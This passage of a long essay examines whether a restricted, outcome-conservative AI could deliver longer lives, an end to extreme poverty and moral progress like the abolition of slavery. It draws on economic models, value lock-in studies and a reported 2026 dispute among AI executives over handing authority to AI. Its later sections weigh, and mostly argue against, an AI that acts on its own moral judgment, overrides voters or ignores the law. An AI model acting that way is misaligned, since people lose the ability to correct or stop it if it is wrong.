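Amodei expects longer healthy lives to help pension systems because there would be more working-age people for each retiree. That depends on when people retire. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 works three years for each year of retirement. To keep that ratio with a lifespan of 150, they would have to work until about 117. If they still stopped at 65, they would spend 85 years in retirement. Very productive AI could make this affordable, but people would then depend on how society chose to share what the AI produced.

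Population growth is less of an obstacle than many people assume. If the number of births each year stayed the same, doubling the average lifespan would eventually double the population. But birth rates are low in most rich countries. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010), in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, projected that with 2005 birth rates and no aging after 60, Sweden's population would grow by only 22% in a century.

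The makeup of the population would change far more. In a stable population with an average lifespan of 80, about 22% of people are under 18. With a lifespan of 150 it would be 12%, and with one of 1,000 years less than 2%, so most people would rarely meet a child. If people had children at 30 and lived to 150, six generations could be alive at once, and people would typically inherit from their parents at 120.

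### Where familiar life ends

Only the first outcome is familiar. Some people already live to 100 in fairly good health, so others can see what such a life is like.

| Outcome | Individual lives | Society | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| More healthy years, up to about 120 | Familiar | Older than today's, but recognizable | Familiar for most cures, strange for reprogramming |
| A lifespan of 150 | Unfamiliar after about 120 | Unfamiliar | Strange |
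| No aging | Unfamiliar | Extremely unfamiliar | Strange |

The pace of change, the fourth kind of unfamiliarity, would be uneven here. AI could invent a treatment very quickly, and people might change their plans for work and marriage as soon as they heard of it. But the extra years of life would still pass at the normal rate. An 80-year-old who stopped aging in 2030 wouldn't turn 150 until 2100. This gives society time to adjust, but it also means nobody can endorse a 150-year life in hindsight until someone has lived one.

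The first outcome is also hard to get without the second. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* cites a projection that eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years to the average life. Slowing aging would delay all the diseases of old age together, but *Tragedy and delight* points out that it would also lengthen life, perhaps by a lot. Leon Kass, the early critic of IVF, argued in a debate with Sinclair that modest success in extending life would probably lead to much larger advances. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, agrees with that prediction, though he wants the advances that Kass fears.

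An outcome-conservative AI that slowed aging would eventually have to decide whether to keep treating a healthy 122-year-old. Stopping the treatment because nobody had ever lived longer would be cruel, and the patient would surely object. The AI could let treatment continue, since a life of 123 years isn't very different from one of 122. But the same reasoning would apply at every later birthday, and it could lead to a society with six living generations and few children, even though nobody had chosen it.

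## Ending extreme poverty

Nine in ten people, more than seven billion, already live above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which is $3 per person per day, adjusted for prices in each country. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) explains that people below the line often can't meet basic needs such as food and shelter. If AI lifted everyone above it, the people it helped would live much as those seven billion do now. Ending extreme poverty is therefore the strongest case for the view that AI's great benefits are possible in a world like one people already know.

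The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people living on less than $3 a day, the line for extreme poverty. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number in 1990 at about 2.3 billion, and most of the fall came from economic growth in East and South Asia. But the share of people in extreme poverty hasn't changed since 2019, and at the growth rates of the past decade the number will be higher in 2030 than it is now. The line is also very low. Another 2.9 billion people live on between $3 and $8.30 a day, and one illness or bad harvest could push many of them back under it.

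### The price of cash

The simplest way to end extreme poverty is to give poor people money. If governments knew exactly what every household consumed, they could raise every poor household to the extreme poverty line for 0.11% to 0.17% of world output. But surveys reach at most about one person in 10,000, and a household that knew its payment depended on its answers would have a reason to understate what it had.

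Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimate the cost using only information that governments can realistically get. They start from surveys that record what each household consumes along with things an official could check, such as what the house is made of. From these they learn a rule that sets each payment by the things an official can check. In an October 2025 draft, the rule is

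payment = max(c − q(x), 0)

where c is the poverty line, x is what officials can see about a household, and q(x) is a low estimate of what such a household consumes. Suppose that 5% of households with a mud floor and no phone live on less than $1.20 per person per day. With a $3 line, the rule could pay every household of that kind $1.80 per person per day, which would bring 95% of them up to the line or above it. Some of them already had $2.50 and would now have $4.30, so part of the money goes further than it needs to.

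In 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor, cutting the poverty rate from 12% to 1% this way would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times what it would cost with perfect information, but 19% of the cost of a basic income for everyone. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3% of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. By comparison, the world spends about 2.2% of its output on alcoholic drinks.

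The true cost is probably higher. The estimate leaves out the expense of delivering the money, and Sahoo and colleagues call the extension to the whole world purely illustrative. In their October draft, which covered 19 countries and mainly used an older poverty line of $2.15, switching to the $3 line raised the cost by half. The same increase worldwide would bring the cost to about 0.45% of output. The payments would also have to continue every year, unless economic growth made them unnecessary. But the estimate also excludes any boost to local economies, and in one Kenyan experiment each dollar transferred expanded village economies by $2.50. Even if the cost were twice the estimate, it would be less than a third of what people spend on alcohol.

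### What AI would add

Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* calls the cost "a rounding error" that the world has chosen not to correct. That seems right about rich countries, which could clearly afford it. Poor countries mostly couldn't pay for it themselves, because the program would cost 11% of GDP in the average country in the October draft. War and bad government are a separate obstacle. More than half of the extremely poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often for those reasons, and it is hard to send cash to a family across a front line.

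The obstacle is largely political, and an AI that overrode voters or ended a civil war by itself would be using very unfamiliar means. It could more easily lower the cost of the $170 billion program by targeting the money better. With perfect information, the program would cost about $31 billion, so better targeting could save at most $139 billion. To save all of that, the AI would have to know what every poor family consumes, and few people would want to live under such close surveillance. Sahoo and colleagues are studying whether satellite images and phone records could make some of the saving possible.

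AI could also help poor people earn more. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank expects much of this to come from small, cheap tools that help doctors diagnose patients, farmers choose crops and governments collect taxes. Such tools would bring people services that are already normal elsewhere. The Bank also estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, while 4.5% are at risk of automation. But these gains depend on very basic investments, since nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet.

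### How South Korea got rich

Life on three dollars a day is still very hard, and raising people's incomes far above that takes economic growth. In 1960 most South Koreans were farmers. Many went hungry each spring during the "barley hump", the weeks after the rice ran out and before the barley ripened. Over the next 30 years, real income per person rose about ninefold, or 7.6% a year. The government directed cheap loans to exporters, and factories moved from making textiles and wigs to making ships and electronics. Military-backed governments ruled for most of that time and often suppressed unions.

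Ordinary life changed almost completely. Life expectancy rose from about 55 to 72, and the share of people living in towns and cities rose from 28% to 74%. Women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than two by 1990. A woman born in a farmhouse without electricity could be living in a Seoul apartment by 40, with a refrigerator, a television and a child at university.

Most of this was new to Koreans but familiar to people in Japan or the United States, so an AI that counted anyone's experience would have had little reason to hold back South Korea's growth. However, growth also brought a change that no rich country had experienced when South Korea set out to catch up with them. By 2024 South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each, the lowest rate of any country. If that rate continued, each generation would be only a little over a third as large as the one before.

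### Growth of 20% a year

Amodei takes as his precedent the East Asian economies, which by his estimate grew about 10% a year. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that rate. In his dream scenario, the spread of new technology adds another 10 percentage points, so poor economies grow by 20% a year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years |
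|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 7.6% (South Korea, per person, 1960–1990) | 9.5 years | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |

Amodei says that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP per person is about $2,000, to China's present level of about $13,000 in 5 to 10 years. It would take slightly over 10 years if income per person grew by 20% a year. But Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so a 20% rise in total output would raise income per person by only about 17%. Incomes would then double every 4.4 years and reach China's level in about 12. That is slower than Amodei suggests but would still be an extraordinary success.

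No country has developed that fast across its whole economy. Equatorial Guinea grew by an average of more than 20% a year for about a decade after its oil boom began in the mid-1990s, but a 2006 survey found that about three quarters of its people were still below the national poverty line. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year.

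Amodei calls 20% annual growth a goal, not the default outcome. He also doubts that governments will, or should, hand economic policy over to an AI, and wonders how to get them to use AI advisers while respecting their right to decide for themselves. People could easily judge a Ghana as rich as today's China, but they would find it harder to judge one whose budget came from an AI. The speed of the change could also cause harm.

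### Whose experience counts

Whether a change like South Korea's is familiar depends on whose experience the designer counts. About 60% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Poverty levels to rise again after decades of progress*, which cites the World Bank. Most people then knew extreme poverty better than the kinds of life that have since replaced it.

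If an outcome-conservative AI treated an outcome as familiar only when the people it was about to affect had experienced it, it would have to ask permission before bringing reliable electricity to a village in Malawi, but not before giving a family in Chicago a second freezer. It would be terrible for the people who had least to face the most obstacles to getting more. But if the AI counted anyone's experience and never asked, it could impose rich-country life on people who valued the way of life it replaced.

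Governments have pressed people to change how they live. In the 1970s, South Korea's New Village Movement pushed villagers to replace thatched roofs with tile or cement, and in some places officials destroyed village shrines as superstition. From the 1950s, Canadian authorities pushed Inuit families to leave their seasonal hunting camps for permanent settlements with schools and clinics. Fewer infants died, but many families lost the life they knew. Suicide had been rare among Inuit, and the rate in the Canadian territory of Nunavut later rose to many times the national average. Coercion and poor housing probably explain a lot of this rise, so it isn't evidence that prosperity itself did the damage, but it does show that people can find a way of life unbearable even though it is ordinary to their neighbors.

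It would be a mistake to conclude that most poor people want to stay as they are. Many have seen life in rich countries on a phone or heard about it from a relative abroad, so they can judge it far better than Amodei's hunter-gatherers could have judged modern society. In Gallup's polls, about a third of adults in sub-Saharan Africa say they would like to move to another country permanently. Most wouldn't, but people may stay for their families or their language and still want to be richer.

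A designer could have the AI make two separate judgments. It could count the experience of anyone, anywhere, when deciding whether people can assess an outcome, but it should ask the people who will live with that outcome when deciding whether to bring it about. Cash does well by this second standard because each family can choose how much of its life to change. National growth does worse because a farmer who wants to keep farming can't stop others from leaving the village. Amodei thinks it would be wrong to force AI's benefits on people who refuse them, but worries that those people could fall further behind. An AI that respected refusals would therefore have to keep the benefits available to those people and their children.

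### When labor earns little

South Koreans escaped poverty mainly by working, and most people's income still comes from work, but AI could change that. In the United States, workers now receive about 60% of national income, called the labor share, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software.

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labor share in 12 industrialized countries is above the level at which wages would be highest, so some further automation should raise pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI that complements human work, because output can grow faster than wages while both rise. But wages fall in that model if AI is a perfect substitute for workers.

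*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and the labor share falls to 45%. Office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, and nearly one in five is unemployed. Everyone else earns 34% more, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, total labor income barely changes. The economy is about $11 trillion larger than it would be without AI, so nearly all of the extra income goes to capital.

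Full automation would go much further. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages fall to zero once AI can do every human task. But this result is more or less built into the equations, because human labor drops out of production.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gets a different answer by treating computing power as scarce. AI can do any job in this model, but doing it uses up computing power that could have done something else. A worker who saves that computing power is still worth paying. In the long run,

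wage = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to do the worker's job, and A is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce. Some workers earn less than this because they do things the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, and that nobody finds worth automating.

Suppose ten workers each do a job that AI would need 100 units of computing power to do, and each unit produces $500 a year. Each worker earns $50,000. If the economy also has 1,000 units of computing power, it produces $1 million a year, half of which is wages. If it has 99,000 units, it produces $50 million. The workers still earn $50,000 each, but their wages are only 1% of the total. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AI but would stop growing with the economy, and the labor share would approach zero.

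Labor's share of output could take a long time to fall close to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform at most about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person takes as much computing power as a brain, the world's total would have to double 23 to 30 times before the work of eight billion people was worth only 1% of output. At the average pace since 2007, that would take roughly 40 to 55 years. The podcast hosts at Empiricrafting think the labor share will probably stay above zero for centuries, because people will still want some things from other people.

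Nobody would have to be poor in such a world. In the ten-worker example, a 10% tax on the income from computing would raise almost ten times the workers' combined wages. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) already considers changes to how the United States taxes capital and to who owns it. Each person's life might also look familiar, since pensioners and heirs live happily without wages.

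A whole society living this way would still be unfamiliar. The nearest examples are oil states such as Kuwait, where citizens live largely on oil money, but migrants do much of the work. Elsewhere, governments depend on taxes from people's work, which gives even selfish rulers a reason to pay for schools and clinics. Workers can also strike. If nearly all income came from data centers, ordinary people would lose both kinds of leverage and depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. In Equatorial Guinea, where the government relied on oil money, much of the population stayed poor through the oil boom.

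An outcome-conservative AI could therefore help with cash, better farming and growth like South Korea's, but it would need permission before it replaced most human labor. An estimate by the research organization RAND gives a rough idea of how much growth would be lost by holding back. It finds that, if AI is safe, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI can replace people completely than when it only assists them. An economy that would otherwise grow by 4% a year would, with that extra growth, be about twice as large after 20 years as it would have been without it. Missing out on that growth could be a very serious loss for people living on $3 a day.

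But it isn't clear that they would get the extra income. South Korea began its climb out of poverty by selling the work of people who would accept low pay, and full automation might leave countries like Malawi with little to sell. They would then need other countries to share their income. If the world economy grew sixfold, ending extreme poverty with cash would cost about 0.05% of output instead of 0.3%. Rich countries could easily afford that, but they can already afford 0.3% and haven't paid it.

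## The abolition of slavery and whether moral progress must outrun approval

Rich countries could pay to end extreme poverty and haven't, so some of the greatest benefits may depend less on technology than on what people come to care about. The abolition of slavery is the best-known change of that kind, and it is a hard test for outcome-conservative AI. If such an AI had been built in 1750 and allowed to bring about only outcomes that people endorsed at the time, it might have preserved slavery.

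### Who approved of slavery in 1750

Britain's rulers approved of the slave trade. In a 1750 law, Parliament called the African trade "very advantageous to Great Britain" and necessary for supplying the colonies with enough slaves "at reasonable rates". That same year, the trustees who ran the colony of Georgia gave up their ban on slavery because settlers kept asking for slaves. Some Quakers, members of a small Protestant group, had protested against slavery since 1688. But other Quakers owned slaves, and in 1738 they expelled Benjamin Lay, who had denounced them for it.

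Enslaved people disapproved of slavery most. They made up about nine tenths of Jamaica's population, and many escaped or rebelled. The Maroons, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants, fought the British there until 1739. The peace treaties required them to return later runaways, so people who fought for their own freedom didn't always oppose slavery everywhere. Still, if everyone in Jamaica had voted on whether to free the enslaved, the majority would almost certainly have voted yes.

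An AI that needed Parliament's approval would have preserved slavery, and might have made it more profitable, while one that needed the approval of most people in Jamaica would have ended it there at once. A rule that required only that a change be familiar would have been less of an obstacle to abolition. A sugar colony without slavery would have been new, but English laborers already worked for wages, and many enslaved people had been free in Africa.

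The AI would probably have learned what people valued from books, laws and newspapers, and enslaved people wrote very few of these. Language models trained only on old writing give some idea of what would happen. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. In response to the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced a hostile stock character, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one made up contradictory population figures. The larger model continued a neutral opening with a birth notice, so these samples don't show how often the prejudice appears. But a model trained on the writing of 1750 could easily reproduce the views of people who published as if everyone held them.

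### Campaigners, rebels and chance

British law began to change in 1772, when a court freed James Somerset, whose owner had tried to ship him from England to Jamaica for sale. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee to end the slave trade. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read autobiography. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures.

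The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery itself in place. Enslaved people rebelled repeatedly, most successfully in the French colony that became Haiti. As many as 60,000 joined a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, and two years later Parliament passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire. It paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The freed people received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

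The Victorian historian W. H. Lecky counted England's campaign against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says that the philosopher William MacAskill essentially agrees, but gives enslaved people across the Atlantic more of the credit. MacAskill also thinks abolition could easily not have happened. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, summarizes his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as arguing that people's values depend far more on historical accident than they seem to.

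Slavery still made money when Parliament ended the British slave trade. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) found that Britain's sugar colonies were growing at the time. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years. Abolition could also be reversed, and Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it.

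Rebellions, however, made slavery dangerous and expensive regardless of what people in London thought. According to *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, antislavery opinion was widespread by the 1780s and perhaps earlier. It didn't take much insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, but people justified slavery because they didn't know how to act on their discomfort.

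The date of abolition seems to have been a matter of luck, but it is much harder to say whether slavery could have lasted until now. Nobody can settle that question, because we can't rerun history. If slavery could have lasted, an AI that merely strengthened the views of influential people in 1750 might have done permanent harm while following its rules.

### Consistency and new principles

Some moral progress consists of applying accepted principles more consistently. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" He was appealing to buyers who already believed that Christians should treat other people as brothers, and asking them to include Africans.

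Other progress requires people to adopt principles they reject. Many Europeans in 1600 thought that rulers had a duty to stamp out heresy. Applying that principle more consistently would have led to more persecution, and to accept religious freedom they had to give it up. The line between the two kinds of progress isn't sharp, because almost any change looks like consistency if the principle is as vague as "treat people well". But the distinction matters for a restricted AI. It can easily show people that they are breaking their own rules, but it has much less to appeal to if the rules themselves are wrong.

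Amodei is optimistic because he thinks progress is mostly of the first kind. He says intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with and accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often don't. He thinks they tend to lead societies towards democracy and equal treatment under the law, though this isn't guaranteed, and that AI would make the logic clearer and get people there sooner.

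But people in ancient Greece and Rome presumably had these intuitions too, and they kept slaves for many centuries. Aristotle thought carefully about justice and still concluded that some people were slaves by nature. A tendency that takes two thousand years to show itself does little to help the people who live in the meantime.

### Unrecognized wrongs

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. One of his arguments is that nearly every past society did something we now find appalling, though most of its members thought they were decent people, so it would be surprising if ours were an exception.

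His other argument is that a society can go wrong in very many ways. It can be mistaken about who counts morally, what is good for them, what it owes them or what its actions cause. Suppose there are 15 possible great wrongs, each with a 10% chance of being real. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. The numbers are invented and the chances aren't independent, but anyone who rejects the conclusion has to be extremely confident about many separate questions.

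A better reply is that modern democracies are good at finding their mistakes, because the people they wrong can usually vote, publish and sue. Enslaved people could do almost none of this. But these remedies don't help anyone who still can't speak up. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of farmed animals. Tens of billions of them live in misery every year, and the series suggests their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

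The debate over farmed animals involves both kinds of progress. Most people already think it wrong to make animals suffer needlessly, and in a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming. Yet nearly all American adults eat meat, most of it from factory farms. An AI could reasonably point out the inconsistency. The view that it is wrong to kill an animal for food even painlessly, however, requires a new principle, which most people reject.

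Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. If they do, people could wrong them by owning them like software or shutting them down in enormous numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the opposite mistake could also be terrible. If digital minds got the vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon outnumber humans and control society, which might destroy whatever is distinctively valuable about human life. We can look back on slavery and see which side was right, but someone who wants an AI to move ahead of public opinion on digital minds first has to work out how they should be treated.

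### AI as an adviser

The most modest role for AI is to inform people and argue with them, but leave the decision to them. Conversation with AI can change moral beliefs, at least a little. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested this on 240 people, using a model trained only on English texts from before 1930. Participants chatted with either this model or a modern one, then predicted how it would judge morally disputed situations. Those who chatted with the pre-1930 model became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The two models also differ in size and ability, so the older model's old-fashioned views may not explain the whole effect.

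The main objection is that an adviser that learns its values from its users may repeat them back and make them harder to change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out when this would happen. In their model, a group of people try to estimate some quantity, and each of them also consults the same AI. The AI learns from what they believe, and they treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The group ends up certain of something false if

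n × a × b > 1

where n is the number of people, a is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and b is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. With both at 0.2 it is 4, and the group never does. People can escape the loop by checking facts elsewhere, which the formula leaves out.

The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who consulted an AI "authority" about four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good. The authority had information only about what the simulated people believed, but in every simulation their opinions converged near one extreme.

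Evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers analyzed 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people over a year, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. But it turned downward on all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures fell with new versions, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. They say they don't yet know why the drops happen.

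Personal assistants could have a similar effect without any false beliefs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume that the values best suited to a society's circumstances keep moving, and that people learn them gradually from experience. Meanwhile, each person's assistant pulls them towards its own picture of their values, which is always somewhat out of date. If the best values move at a steady speed, the person trails them by

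lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and w is how quickly the person learns. The lag is in time steps. With w at 0.05, a person without an assistant is 20 steps behind. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1 doubles that to 40, while one that updates five times as fast brings it down to 24. Simulations with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants also found that a stronger pull slowed people's recovery from sudden social change.

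This is a good argument for assistants that keep up with their users. But in the model, good values are those that fit a person's surroundings, and a planter's belief in slavery fitted Jamaica in 1750 very well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be a moral necessity, but under their equations Benjamin Lay would be badly adapted.

### AI that works out what people would want

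A more ambitious role for the AI is to act on what people would want if they were wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, proposed this in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

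John Newton's case shows the appeal of an AI that could predict how people's moral views will change. When he took command of his first slave ship in 1750, he was already a sincere Christian and saw no conflict between his faith and the slave trade. He later became a clergyman, wrote "Amazing Grace", and in 1788 published a pamphlet against the trade, calling it "a business at which my heart now shudders". An AI that could have predicted in 1750 what Newton would come to believe by 1788 might have spared many people.

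However, other captains retired rich and never changed their minds. The AI would need a rule for deciding which changes count as growing wiser, and people disagree about that too. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a general version of this objection, arguing that views about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, so the same disagreement arises over them. It adds that even if objective moral facts exist, that doesn't provide a way to infer the correct values from people's behavior. People today also couldn't check the answer Yudkowsky's proposal gave, because they would already have to be wiser to recognize it as correct.

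A related, more practical approach is to learn from history how values change and project the trend. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to train 18 language models, two for each century, to stand in for the people of their time. It summarized each model's values with 19 numbers, based on the model's answers to about 5,000 moral questions. It then moved forward a century at a time and tested whether an AI could keep up with changing values, anticipate later ones, and avoid holding people back when its own answers influenced them.

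One kind of AI adopted each century's values, and another projected the trend two centuries ahead. On the test of anticipating later values, projection scored higher with one standard training method (29.5 to 23.3) but lower with another (30.1 to 31.7). On the test with mutual influence, the best scores were nearly equal, at 39.0 for projection and 38.6 for adopting each century's values. Projection therefore gave no consistent advantage, and the researchers call their results exploratory. They also warn that the models have limited ability to reflect historical values, likely in part because they built them from Llama 3, which had already been trained on a great deal of modern text.

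A deeper problem with the scoring is that the AI gets credit for matching later centuries, so whatever happened next counts as progress. If slavery had spread across the world after 1800, an AI would have scored well by predicting it.

### AI that acts first

The boldest role for AI is to do what is right before people agree. One version would replace people's preferences with a fixed standard. *Position* (2026), which proposes that AI follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, argues that even coherent and widely shared preferences can drive societies towards collapse. It says AI should aim for competence and adapt to local values, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. But slavery was lawful in Britain's colonies until the 1830s, so a lawful AI would have sent runaways back to their owners.

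An AI could instead follow its own moral judgment and ignore the law. The history of antislavery gives a reason to worry about this. In the 1880s King Leopold II of Belgium gained control of the Congo partly by promising to fight the slave trade, and nobody in the Congo could remove him. His officials forced people to gather rubber, and violence, hunger and disease killed enormous numbers, perhaps millions. Leopold was a hypocrite, and a well-made AI might be sincere, but people would have just as little power to stop it if it was wrong.

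### The argument of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly about this kind of power in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing disease or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to keep it from deciding. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

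Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

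Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which might decide faster but would still deprive people of self-determination, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. Amodei said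 he had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its original report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

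The executives publicly agree that AI shouldn't govern, but they differ over how much people can delegate to it before it is in effect governing. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but the tasks people delegate could add up to most of what governments do.

Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, so people can check whether the AI in a self-driving car is doing well. The comparison doesn't extend to slavery in 1750, when people had no such agreed measure. Planters and the people they enslaved would have judged the same outcome in opposite ways, and a record of excellent decisions about medicine or traffic wouldn't have shown that an AI could choose between those judgments.

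### Persuasion and the cost of waiting

British ships took about 1.9 million people from Africa between 1751 and the end of the trade. Abolitionists persuaded Parliament far too late to help them. An AI that had stopped the trade in 1750 over Parliament's objections would have done enormous good. The objections of slave owners, many of which Parliament itself eventually overruled, would have been no reason for it to wait.

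But the makers of an AI in 1750 would probably have been people whom Parliament trusted, and the AI would have learned right and wrong from them. If they had given it the power to overrule everyone else, it would more likely have crushed the next slave rebellion than freed the rebels. Giving an AI that power today would be safe only if its makers could tell that its morals were better than their own, and nobody knows how to tell that.

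For this reason, moral progress needs AI to help people change their minds much more than it needs AI to impose outcomes they reject. An AI in 1750 could have told English readers what happened on slave ships and published the testimony of enslaved people. It could also have made slavery less profitable by helping beet sugar compete sooner with cane sugar grown by enslaved people. A German chemist had extracted sugar from beets in 1747, but the first beet-sugar factory didn't open until the start of the 1800s. Today, an AI could similarly help make meat without animals cheap enough that people would choose it.

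A restricted AI can do all this, provided it also keeps its users' opinions open to change and counts the refusal of everyone affected by an outcome. The second condition would have been enough to stop an AI from supporting slavery. It is much harder to apply to a chicken, which can't refuse in words, or to a digital mind that has learned to say whatever its owner wants. People would first have to decide that such beings count, and if that took as long as Britain took to abolish slavery, the restriction could do great harm.

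## A century of change in a decade: speed as a source of unfamiliarity

A good change can come too late, as abolition did for most of the people it could have helped, but it can also come too fast. Most people would welcome a cure for cancer and an end to tedious work, but they might be less pleased if both arrived in the same few years as new weapons and the collapse of their profession.

### The compressed century

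Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". By his estimate, biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and these drive more than half of the field's progress. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. The same few researchers also tend to make several such discoveries. Amodei concludes that the scarce resource is talent, and that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. This evidence is suggestive, but looking back at famous successes reveals the missed chances and leaves out the clever ideas that failed.

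Amodei doesn't expect AI to make research a hundred times as fast, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another. Sometimes researchers lack data, as in particle physics, where they can't choose between theories without more results from accelerators. Chaotic systems stay hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Laws, habits and governments slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits. AI could get around some of these obstacles in time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one.

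In his footnote about what society can absorb, he replies to readers who find this forecast tame. He says tame is good, because "there's only so much change people can handle at once". He doesn't say how he arrived at that limit. If the limit is roughly where he puts it, the 1,000-year version would exceed it about tenfold.

### What stays slow

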